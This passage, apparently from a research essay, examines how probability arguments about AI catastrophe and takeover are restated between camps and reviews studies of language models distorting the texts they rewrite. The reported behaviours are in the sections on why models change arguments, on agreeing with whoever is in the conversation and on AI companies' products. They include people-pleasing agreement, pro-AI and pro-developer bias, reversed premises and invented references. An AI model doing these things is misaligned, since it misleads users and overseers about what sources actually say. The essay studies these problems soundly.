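Soares presented survival as the outcome that requires several things to go right. He suggested that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, leaving a 22.5% chance of survival. These numbers illustrated the form of the argument and were not his own estimates. Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, its overall chance would roughly double, to about 46%.

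The choice between the two forms can change the estimate, and the right choice depends on how the world works. Suppose five companies each have an independent 20% chance of deploying an AI that takes over. The chance that at least one does is 67%, but a forecaster who reads "some AI systems seek power" and pictures a single company may answer 20%. If MIRI thinks safety requires every developer to succeed, a restatement has to say so, because the six premises don't include the number of developers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that one multiplication for all AI risk would obscure differences between mechanisms. An AI that escapes control, a person who misuses an obedient one and a society that gradually hands over its decisions would each need different steps in the calculation.

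*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that listing many routes to the same outcome can also mislead. Ten independent routes to catastrophe with a 2% chance each give a total of 18%, but a writer who overestimates each at 5% gets 40%. Each 5% estimate looks modest, and the writer can always think of another route.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from survival instead. It describes four ways humanity could survive: AI development reaches a scientific limit, people ban further progress, powerful AI systems have goals that leave humanity alone, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom follows if all four fail. Sceptics then have to say which story they rely on and defend it, so they carry more of the burden of proof. However, the probability of doom is still a product of four probabilities. If each story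 has a 50% chance of failing after the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 6.25%, so readers who prefer middling numbers will still get a fairly low estimate.

Leonard Dung, a philosopher who replied to the paper, recommends using both approaches. People who list ways for AI to destroy humanity will miss some, so their total is a lower bound on the probability of destruction. People who list ways to survive will also miss some, so their estimate of that probability is an upper bound. For example, many rival AI systems might keep one another in check, which Dung thinks fits poorly into any of the four stories. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. These are true bounds only if the individual probabilities are sound, which Soares doubts. But if a model gave forecasters both versions, its choice of form would not determine their answer.

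### What forecasters can say in reply

Forecasters can accept most of these warnings and still multiply probabilities along a chain. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied to Yudkowsky, who had criticised his estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would work. Kaufman had used conditional probabilities and saw only one serious route to revival. He pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, and said this works much better than guessing the final rate. He also argued that two failed forecasts were too few to condemn the method. However, businesses have data on each step, and nobody has such data for an AI takeover.

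Carlsmith replied that some arguments do require more things to be true than others. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them needs several unlikely events, and a fair restatement should include them all. Going straight to the conclusion, or compressing the argument into very few premises, can hide how much has to happen. If a hidden factor connects the premises, Carlsmith would make that factor a premise too.

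Laying out an argument as a chain of steps lets readers find the step they disagree with, which is a strong reason not to reject chains altogether. If MIRI gives only a conclusion and a high probability, a forecaster can only accept or reject it. Carlsmith's two-step alternative was to estimate the chance of AGI by 2070 and then the chance that MIRI is right about what follows. This allows for any correlation among MIRI's reasons but leaves out the reasons themselves, so the reader can only decide how much to trust MIRI.

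The reply shows that a chain is useful, but not that it is faithful. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) represents Yudkowsky's view as 0.95 × 1 × 1, fitted to an estimate of more than 95% from a public list. The product is nearly right, but Yudkowsky wrote of such chains, "I've never used this style of reasoning", and the two factors of 1 suggest that he is certain about particular steps when he may not be. A better restatement would present the chain as a tool for the reader, state that Yudkowsky rejects this style of reasoning, and name the common causes that might make all the steps fail together.

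### Restating a base rate as a mechanism

A model can distort forecasters' arguments just as much when it translates them for MIRI's researchers. Freitas-Groff's argument from inventions gives a 4.5% chance of extinction after ten alarming inventions that proved harmless. The model might turn this into a causal claim that new technologies spread slowly enough for people to notice and fix problems, and that AGI will too.

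That version adds a premise about why past inventions were harmless. Freitas-Groff counts them without giving a reason, so the argument allows for causes that nobody has identified. MIRI could answer the restatement by arguing that a superhuman AI would prevent people from fixing it. That would refute the suggested mechanism but leave the record of harmless inventions unchanged. To answer the original argument, MIRI has to show that AGI does not belong on the list, or that the list is weak evidence about AGI.

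The restatement also leaves out how new evidence would change the estimate. An eleventh harmless invention would lower it from 4.5% to 4.2%. If the eleventh had instead caused extinction on another inhabited planet, and we had learned of it, the estimate would rise to 12.5%. We can't calculate either change from the claim that people notice and fix problems. That claim also makes the argument sound reassuring, when a 4.5% chance of extinction is alarming.

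Carlsmith's outside-view doubts would be even harder to restate. He suspects that detailed visions of the future generally fail, often for reasons their authors never considered. If he could name what would make his own vision fail, he could add it to the chain. A faithful restatement for MIRI would have to keep the doubt as a claim about the track record of such visions and include the question of what makes MIRI's vision an exception.

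### What counts as a catastrophe

A restatement can keep every step of an argument and still change the claim by defining a term differently. The main question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration counted extinction and "unrecoverable collapse" as catastrophes. Collapse meant that either world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years. A commenter objected that this covered only about a quarter of the catastrophe they expected from AI takeover. In several of the commenter's scenarios, AI systems control nearly all resources and the economy grows very fast, but many people stay alive. The question would then resolve as "no catastrophe" even though humanity had lost control of its future.

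The researchers had considered a broader definition, closer to the loss of humanity's long-term potential, but struggled to write criteria for deciding whether that had happened. Their advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough. As a check, the researchers also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of people would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median answers were 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics, which is good evidence that the disagreement did not depend on the exact threshold for deaths. But a takeover that kills few people would not be covered by this question either.

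The definition matters when comparing estimates. Carlsmith gives a 95% probability that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, even if people survive. If only a quarter of his catastrophes also met the institute's definition, his 5.1% estimate would fall to about 1.3%, even though he expected the same events. Cappelen and colleagues use a different definition, which includes a world where people can no longer make meaningful choices but excludes one where AI systems rule and people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

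Forecasters have good reason to prefer the institute's version, because they want questions they can score. But scoring is one of their own standards of evidence, and applying it here removed part of what the other side feared. A restatement can use the narrower question if it also names the outcomes left out. Sienicki and Sienicki separate extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment for a similar reason, since evidence that AI could cause one may be only weak evidence that it could cause the others.

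### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a third position, that a single probability is often the wrong way to express what people think about AI risk. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a six-sided die to distinguish randomness from ignorance. If you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, you might give a star a probability of 1/3. But you know of only one star, so your Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour, is 1/6. Only two sides are certainly blank, so the other four could all have stars, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance.

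Lohn proposes that experts assessing AI risk divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is 1 − *N*, and the probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). An expert with the values 0.25, 0.75 and 0 gives a probability of 25%, and so does one with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The first expert claims to know the odds, while the second has hardly any evidence either way and gives a catastrophe a Plausibility of 0.997. A restatement that reports only "25%" would hide this difference.

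Lohn also shows that two groups could have equal Belief and still give very different probabilities. The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 collaboration began with medians of 0.1% and 25%. Both could have a Belief of 0.0005 if the sceptics had an *N* of 0.4995 and the concerned group had one of 0.0015. They would then agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is, but disagree about the case against it and how much they don't know. Lohn doubts that the groups thought this, and nobody asked them. He also drops a distinction himself when he describes the concerned group's estimate as a probability of extinction, because the question also counted collapse.

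The unstated part of an estimate also matters when someone combines experts' estimates. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they don't know about the rest, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe happening, the combined Belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict. Lohn admits that such rules can have paradoxical results, and that people may be worse at estimating Belief and Plausibility because they have had less practice.

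Forecasters would also notice a weakness in his formula for probability, which gives the expert with 99.6% ignorance a 25% probability from the ratio of two tiny amounts of evidence. A forecaster who knew so little would probably start from a base rate and might end up far below 25%. The camps would disagree, too, about how to divide the weight between evidence and ignorance. MIRI would count its theory of goal-directed systems as strong evidence for catastrophe, while many forecasters might assign most of that weight to ignorance.

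Lohn's practical advice does not depend on the formula. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, that it will not. Someone preparing a restatement could first ask the source camp the same questions. A forecaster would then learn whether a low estimate rests on evidence of safety or mostly on a lack of evidence of danger, and MIRI could explain how much of its confidence comes from theory.

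## How language models change the arguments they restate

Even if MIRI's argument can be put in forecasters' terms, a language model may not do it faithfully. Researchers have tested models on related tasks. In some studies, the model gets only a question or a position and has to write the argument itself. In others, it edits or summarises a finished text, which is much closer to translation.

### Essays by people and by five models

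Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared the range of arguments that people and models produce. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* series Room for Debate, in which several invited writers answered the same question. They added 448 longer replies from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. Five models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions.

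The models wrote essays under three conditions. In the first, they got only the question. In the second, they had to write a set of essays at once and vary the claims, reasons and structure as widely as possible. In the third, they got a short description of one of the human writers, including that person's main argument, background and tone, and had to write an essay from the same point of view.

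Another model extracted the main argument and the supporting reasons from each essay. It then judged whether each pair of arguments in a debate was equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. An argument was unique if no other argument in its group was equivalent to it or strongly overlapped with it. An argument is more likely to find a match in a large group, so Kim and colleagues calculated a unique rate for samples of equal size. For a group of *n* arguments, in which argument *i* has *dᵢ* matches, the unique rate in samples of size *m* is the average over all the arguments of

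C(*n* − 1 − *dᵢ*, *m* − 1) / C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that a random sample containing argument *i* contains none of its matches. Suppose nine people answer a question and exactly two of them make the same argument. If one of the two is in a sample of five, the other has a 50% chance of being left out, so the argument counts as half unique.

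In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique. Kim and colleagues also gave the models only the question and took one typical argument from each model, and 3.4% of these were unique. The figures for *Boston Review* were 78.6% and 18.4%. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the gap, because two people checked 100 pairs of main arguments and each agreed with the judging model 93% of the time about whether the arguments in a pair substantially overlapped.

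In one debate, the question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models wrote that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but give up the anxious pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. Others wrote about the importance of hand washing, advertising that exploits social anxiety, and religious purification as a search for the sacred. The editors presumably invited people who would disagree, which makes the human essays a demanding comparison, but the agreement among models from five different companies is still striking.

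Asking the models for variety helped up to a point. When asked, between 45% and 82% of a model's main arguments were unique among its own essays, but a typical model reproduced only about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models found 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made.

The models also took weaker positions. On questions with two clear sides, 76.1% of the human essays strongly supported one side, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. Asking for variety raised the models' figure only to 66.4%. This result is less reliable, because one researcher checked the labels on only 20 essays and agreed with 70% of them.

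### Guessing a writer's reasons

People who share a conclusion often have different reasons for it. To compare reasons, Kim and colleagues picked 16 *New York Times* debates in which at least three people and all five models made the same main argument. The table shows how many supporting reasons were unique within each group. The strict standard counts two reasons as a match only if they are equivalent, while the looser one also accepts a strong overlap.

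| Essays compared | Unique reasons (strict) | Unique reasons (looser) |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 94.9% | 41.0% |
| Five models, given only the question | 60.6% | 9.1% |
| Five models, asked for variety | 81.0% | 22.9% |
| Five models, given the same writer's sketch | 56.4% | 6.8% |
| One model, given different writers' sketches | 72.7% | 18.4% |

The sketches make the task more like translation, because the model has to argue for someone else's position. They did keep the models to that position, since five models given the same sketch gave very similar reasons. But a single model's reasons varied much less from sketch to sketch than the reasons given by the people it was writing for.

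Kim and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with those the human writers had given. With the sketches, 12.8% of the reasons had an equivalent in the other set, and 42.9% had at least a strong overlap. Without the sketches, the figures were 9.7% and 43.8%. Giving the models a writer's main argument, background and tone therefore made hardly any difference.

People who shared a main argument also seldom gave equivalent reasons (first row of the table), so another person might have guessed as poorly as the models did. The result is mainly a reason to be cautious about tools such as CONSIDER, which supply an opponent's reasons without consulting a real opponent's text.

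The models' reasons were also more general. In a debate about cybersecurity, a human writer pointed out that companies could prevent breaches cheaply with complex passwords and frequent software updates. The reason in MiniMax's essay was that the damage from a breach extends far beyond the company responsible. Reasons this general can often support either side. In 26 two-sided debates, two model essays on opposite sides shared 12.7% of their reasons on average, compared with 6.5% for human essays. Making MIRI's argument this general would remove Stockfish and the taste for sugar, and leave only the point that advanced AI may develop unintended goals.

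However, Kim and colleagues never gave the models a human essay to restate. A model that translates MIRI's essay can read MIRI's reasons and does not need to guess them. The results are most relevant where the essay leaves a premise unstated and the model has to supply one. Koçak and colleagues found such gaps in the arguments for most of the conclusions they studied.

### Editing a finished text

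*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same first drafts using the same comments. Some instructions asked for a general improvement, and others only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

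Abdulhai and colleagues converted each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short distance in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, to a region that contained no human essays. This happened even when the instruction was to correct only the grammar.

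Embeddings also respond to style, and in their general revisions the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and used at least 57% more adjectives. The distances may therefore exaggerate how much the meaning changed, and individual examples are better evidence. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the premise, dropped "perhaps" and added a condition. The conclusion was still roughly the student's, but it no longer followed from the premise.

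The expert's comments could ask for changes in content, so even a model asked for a grammar edit had some reason to change more than the grammar. But Abdulhai and colleagues report that the comments made the models' essays less uniform.

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, reached a more favourable conclusion using some of the same essays. They asked several older, openly available models to improve arguments and measured 57 features of the results, focusing on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Most of the rewrites were shorter than the originals, with longer words and merged sentences. Two reviewers who did not know which version was which preferred the rewrite 79% of the time. Huber and Niklaus read a sample themselves and saw no significant change in meaning.

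An automatic classifier found about five to nine fewer premises in the average rewritten essay on self-driving cars. Much of this apparent loss may arise because the classifier labels whole sentences, so it counted two premises as one when Llama had merged them into a single sentence. But merging can still do harm if readers can no longer tell whether each premise supports the conclusion on its own or the argument needs both.

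Llama also kept one student's doubtful claim that a confused self-driving car might drive down a flight of stairs, and did not explain it. This would be a fault in an editor, but a translator should keep an argument's weak points, because a restatement without them becomes a steelman. Llama was less reliable with references, and sometimes invented new ones when the original essay contained some.

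The two studies used different models and instructions and measured different things, which may explain part of their disagreement. The reviewers in Huber and Niklaus's study chose the better argument, and they could prefer a rewrite because it departed from the original. No one in either study asked the students whether the new versions still expressed what they had meant.

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Among those who had the model write much of the text, the share of neutral essays was 69% higher than in the group without a model. People who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like those written without it. Participants chose how much to rely on the model, so those with weak opinions may have relied on it more. The heavy users felt that their essays were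 less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them. So even if MIRI's researchers were pleased with a restatement, they would still have to check it against the original.

### Losing the limits of a claim

A short restatement of a claim often drops its conditions first. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a result as broadened if the summary turned a statement about certain patients into one about patients in general, put a finding about one sample into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

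The table shows the share of 100 medical abstracts, and of some of the models' summaries of them, that contain at least one such broad conclusion. The simple prompt was only a request for a summary, while the accuracy prompt added an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
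| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made most of these models worse, and across the whole study it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Someone who tells a model to restate MIRI's argument accurately therefore can't assume that the instruction has worked. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token, helped more. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7.

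None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original texts in how often their summaries drew broad conclusions. Claude 2's rate was almost identical to that of the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew broad conclusions in 40% of its summaries, which was close to a significant difference. Expert summaries in a medical digest were not significantly broader than the articles they described, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and they differed enough that the choice of model clearly matters.

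Not every change Peters and Chin-Yee counted is a serious error. Using the present tense in a summary, for example, may be reasonable. Human writers also broaden claims, as in the published summary of Carlsmith's report. But the conditions attached to claims matter a great deal in the AI risk dispute, because both MIRI's prediction and Christiano's coin-flip estimate depend on them.

Models can thus distort an argument by weakening its position or by overstating its claims. Their essays on disputed questions took weaker positions than people's essays did, while their summaries of research made bolder claims than the originals. Both changes remove specifics from the source. A careless restatement of MIRI's argument could do both, by softening "upward of 90%" to "a serious risk" and leaving out the conditions under which MIRI expects that outcome.

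These losses could add up when one model restates another's restatement. If each rewriting has a 95% chance of keeping a particular condition, the condition has a 77% chance of surviving five rewritings and a 60% chance of surviving ten. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models' edits mostly moved essays in the same direction, so the changes would probably cancel out less than random ones would. The drift might slow down once a text already reads like a model's own work, because the next edit would have less to change, but the details would already be gone by then. A project like Live Theory should therefore generate each reader's version from the source, not from another reader's copy.

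### Why models change arguments

One likely cause is training on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Kim and colleagues scored the essays in their study with two reward models and four other automatic evaluators. In most debates, all six gave higher scores to essays with common arguments than to essays with unique ones. When a person and a language model had made the same main argument, both reward models gave a higher score to the language model's essay in every debate.

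A model trained on such scores would learn to avoid unusual arguments. This is only a possible explanation, since some arguments are common because they are good, but it would also account for the hedging. Most people comparing two answers about AI would probably find "experts disagree, but the risk deserves attention" more reasonable than "extinction is the default outcome". The reviewers preferred Llama's rewrites 79% of the time, which shows how easily a rewritten argument can please readers, whether or not it is faithful.

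Another likely cause is that small communities contribute little of the text that models learn from. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) gives an early example from GPT-3. In 2021, before OpenAI had done much to train the model to follow instructions, Johnson and colleagues asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. GPT-3 presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. It turned Simone de Beauvoir's feminist criticism into dating advice. More than 93% of its training text was in English, and Johnson and colleagues think that American values replaced those of the sources. Its summaries of United Nations documents were more stable, perhaps because many countries had already negotiated the wording.

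Models have improved a great deal since then, and the sketches in Kim and colleagues' study kept newer models to the position they were meant to argue for. The errors are now usually smaller and harder to notice, although Claude Haiku's reversed premise was as bad as some of GPT-3's errors. The old pattern is still a useful guide to where errors are likely. Models should make fewer errors with a statement that many groups have agreed on than with a text by a single group with unusual assumptions, such as a MIRI essay.

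Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of AI safety, made a related complaint in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024). He found models useful for programming but got "garbage" when he discussed his own field with them. He thought a shortage of training text might be part of the reason. He was mostly describing versions of Claude before Claude 3, and Claude 3 already seemed somewhat better to him. The mathematical results Christiano cited have since made it hard to believe that models are generally bad at abstract reasoning.

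To explain invented references, Demski suggested thinking of a model as a good guide to what people might plausibly write. If it lacks a particular fact, it supplies a likely one. A model that had read little by MIRI might similarly fill a gap in MIRI's argument with what a typical person worried about AI would think. One remedy is to give the model more writing from the source camp. A commenter on Demski's essay described a chatbot that did this by searching a collection of AI safety articles and forum posts before it answered.

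Specialised terms cause errors too. A literal Polish translation of "alignment" is *wyrównanie*, which suggests levelling a floor or settling accounts, so a Polish reader would soon notice the mistake. When a model restates an argument within English, the word stays the same and the mistake is harder to see. "Goal", "default" and "miracle" appear in training data far more often in their everyday senses than in Yudkowsky's. Even Ngo, who knew the field well, misread "miracle". Giving the model a short list of the source camp's definitions along with the text would be a simple precaution.

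### Agreeing with whoever is in the conversation

Demski also complained of a "bland, people-pleasing attitude". The models agreed enthusiastically with whatever he said and summarised his points back to him. A forecaster who discussed MIRI's argument with such a model might get praise for each objection and never learn how MIRI would reply.

Arguments can also change a model's answers without any flattery. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five openly available models 30 controversial questions about history, politics and religion, with and without a short list of arguments for one side. When the models had to answer yes or no, gpt-oss-120b mostly took that side on 13% of the questions without the arguments and 60% with them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 10% to 43%. Arguments about unrelated questions had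 less effect, so the models were responding at least partly to the content.

This could help a translator, since a model that has just read MIRI's essay may write more easily from MIRI's point of view. But it also makes the model's answers less reliable when it is asked, in the same conversation, whether the argument is sound or the restatement fair. Someone who wants a second opinion should start a new conversation and supply both sides' arguments.

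A translator has to state views on both sides of a dispute, and some models do this more readily than others. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains about 115,000 pairs of prompts based on controversies described in Wikipedia. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes that they are a necessary part of economic development. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model scores high if it keeps to one view in both answers and low if it argues for whichever view each prompt suggests. Refusing both prompts earns full marks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 66 and refused 8% of the prompts, while the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19 and refused almost none.

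Gupta and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of consistent values. The GPT-5 model's flexibility looks more useful for translation, because a model that argues only for views it endorses could serve at most one of the camps. But the prompts asked what the model itself believed, so the scores do not show how well any of the models states a view it attributes to someone else. A model can reasonably decline to say it believes in sweatshops and still explain an economist's case for them. A user who wants MIRI's argument should therefore ask for it as MIRI's.

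Answering objections on an author's behalf is harder than summarising. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, tested models on scientific papers and their reviews. OpenAI's o3 identified claims in grant proposals with 96% accuracy. But when classifying an author's reply as accepting a reviewer's criticism, disputing it or doing neither, o3 was right only 49.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 32.5% of the time, which is about chance. A much smaller model did better than o3 after training on such tasks, so the ability seems to be teachable.

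Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona also conclude that models are far worse at writing replies to reviewers than at summarising reviews, but their evidence is mixed. The replies o3 wrote shared few words with the authors' own but scored as high as its summaries on a measure of similarity in meaning. OpenAI and Google have released much stronger models since then. Still, a model that can't distinguish conceding a point from rejecting it could badly misrepresent the exchanges between Ngo and Yudkowsky, in which a partial concession often comes just before the main objection.

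### AI companies' products and the case against AI

The companies that make the leading models have an interest in the dispute, because MIRI wants governments to stop them from building more powerful AI. A forecaster who asks Claude or ChatGPT to explain MIRI's argument is therefore relying on a product of one of these companies.

A model could favour its developer without anyone intending it. Demski noticed that whenever he discussed alignment with Claude, it presented Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, as the solution. He thinks that Anthropic only meant to teach Claude some facts about itself, and that the enthusiasm was a side effect. If a restatement of MIRI's argument ended with a hopeful paragraph about the developer's safety methods, it would contain a premise that MIRI rejects. The anecdote concerns old models, but the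 same thing could happen with any model whose training includes material about its developer.

More recent measurements have found a bias in favour of AI in general. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, some from large companies and some openly available. When the models were asked for advice about investments, courses, careers and start-ups, 75% of their lists included something related to AI, usually in first place. Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists, so Trabelsi and colleagues also compared the models' estimates with official data. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the models' salary predictions by about 10%, while the AI jobs in the data paid only 2.7% more than similar jobs. The models also overestimated how many qualifications AI courses award, by about 28% more than for other computing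 courses. Every model showed a bias in both comparisons.

It is unclear how this bias would affect an argument about catastrophe. The models overestimated how much AI matters in the economy, and MIRI also expects AI to become extremely powerful. A model could exaggerate AI's abilities when restating MIRI's case, yet play down the claim that nobody could control such a system. The edited essays on self-driving cars are more directly relevant, because Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models tended to shift them towards support for the technology. However, Huber and Niklaus looked for a general bias towards positive language and did not find one. Llama mostly made the tone more neutral.

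A direct test could have a model restate two arguments with the same structure and stated confidence, one about AI and the other about a danger such as engineered viruses. If the model consistently weakened the argument about AI more, its developer's interests would be one possible explanation. Comparing models from several companies may be easier, but it is a weak safeguard because several models could agree on a restatement that MIRI would reject. The five models in Kim and colleagues' study came from competing companies and still made nearly the same arguments.

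## Trials of AI between people who disagree

Even a perfect restatement of MIRI's argument might not help forecasters think about AI risk, because they might skim it or use it only to prepare better rebuttals. Researchers have tested AI as an intermediary between people who disagree in several settings, including a dispute among psychologists and online conversations about gun laws. They mostly measured whether people liked the result, treated each other better or changed their views, but a restatement can have any of these effects and still misrepresent the original.

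### A dispute about faces

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest case to translation between research camps, an adversarial collaboration about how people perceive minorities. The dispute began in 2022, when Rasha Kardosh, Asael Sklar and three co-authors published an experiment in PNAS in which White Americans looked at displays of Black and White faces and estimated the share of each. Participants overestimated the smaller group's share more when a quarter of the faces were Black than when a quarter were White. The researchers thought that people notice and remember rare things especially well, and that knowing a group is a minority in society makes its members stand out even more.

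Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, offered a simpler explanation for the difference. The Black faces were darker, so they stood out more against the white background. They repeated the experiment with 199 people, using a white background for some and a black one for others, and found that the difference depended on the background. Another 195 people made the same pattern of errors when dark and light grey discs replaced the faces.

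Language models did much of the work of identifying exactly where the camps disagreed, which *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists as the first step of an adversarial collaboration. They extracted and organised each camp's propositions, which helped the team find the central disagreements. The models also produced the initial designs for experiments. People refined these into two preregistered experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

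They settled on asking whether people overestimate a minority in a display even more when it is also a minority in their own community. The experiments therefore varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities. The table shows why this could separate the two explanations, with Black and White faces on a white background as an example.

| Participants live among | Social explanation: larger overestimate for | Brightness explanation: larger overestimate for |
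|---|---|---|
| Mostly White people | Black faces | Black faces |
| Mostly Black people | White faces | Black faces |

The original experiment had White American participants, so it covered only the first row, where the explanations agree. The explanations disagree in the second row because moving to another community changes who counts as a minority but not how bright the faces are.

The results favoured the social explanation. People generally overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when that group was also a minority where they lived. Brightness may also matter, since social knowledge cannot explain the errors people made about grey discs. The two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results.

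### Did the models state each camp's view correctly?

Kardosh, Sklar and Ran Hassin from one camp, and all four signatories of the letter from the other, are co-authors of the PNAS article, so they could object to a misstatement of their position before it was published. MIRI would have less protection if a forecaster asked a chatbot for MIRI's views. But co-authors approve an article as a whole, usually after the experiments are over. It would be best for each camp to mark every proposition attributed to it as right, wrong or incomplete before anyone designs an experiment. Otherwise, a well-designed experiment could test a misstated proposition that nobody believes.

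A camp's central claim can also depend on whom it is arguing with. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) answered critics who attribute overestimates of minority size to surveys. The critics argue that people who are unsure of a group's size shift their answers towards the size they would expect. Kardosh and Sklar replied that when 45% of the faces in a display were Black, people's estimates were above 50%. Shifting towards an expected size of less than half could not produce those estimates. Kardosh and Sklar also cited the larger overestimate for Black faces than for White ones, and accepted that the critics' mechanism probably contributes alongside their own.

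This letter does not mention brightness, the main issue in the dispute with Gayet. A model that read only the letter might report the camp's main claim as "minorities stand out in everyday perception as well as in surveys". A model that read the earlier exchange would report a claim about social knowledge. Both reports would be accurate, but only the second would have led to the right experiment. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint when Shah summarised his "main argument", because Yudkowsky had tailored that argument to Ngo's questions.

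### New data or better restatement?

Mellers and colleagues point out that they did not compare their procedure with an adversarial collaboration without AI, or with any other way of resolving a dispute, so their work shows that a collaboration that uses models can succeed, but not that the models caused the success.

The new data alone could explain the convergence. Suppose one camp is 80% confident in the social explanation and the other 20%, and both agree that a certain result is ten times more likely if that explanation is true than if it is false. The result multiplies each camp's odds by ten. The first camp's odds rise from 4:1 to 40:1, or 97.6% confidence, and the second's rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or 71.4%. The gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to about 26, even if neither camp understands the other any better.

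However, the calculation assumes that the camps agree on what the result would mean. If the doubters thought the result only one and a half times as likely under the social explanation, their confidence would rise to just 27%, and the gap would grow to about 70 points. A clear list of propositions could therefore help indirectly, by getting both sides to commit to an interpretation before they know whom it will benefit. To measure this gain in reasoning, researchers could ask both camps how confident they are and how they interpret each possible result, before and after they see the models' list, and again after the experiment. For comparison, they would also need similar disputes in which people prepared the list.

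By contrast, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration spent weeks on each other's arguments, had no decisive experiment to run, and hardly changed their views. The two projects differ in too many ways for a proper comparison, but the difference in outcome fits the view that data was mainly responsible for progress in the dispute about faces.

### The model as an impartial observer

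Mellers and colleagues also suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. This could help where each camp suspects the other of choosing an experiment that favours its own side. But a model can seem fair and still influence the outcome, as Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* They gave 50 experts in causal inference an AI agent to help them analyse data and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for its option, and the experts did not know about the coin flip.

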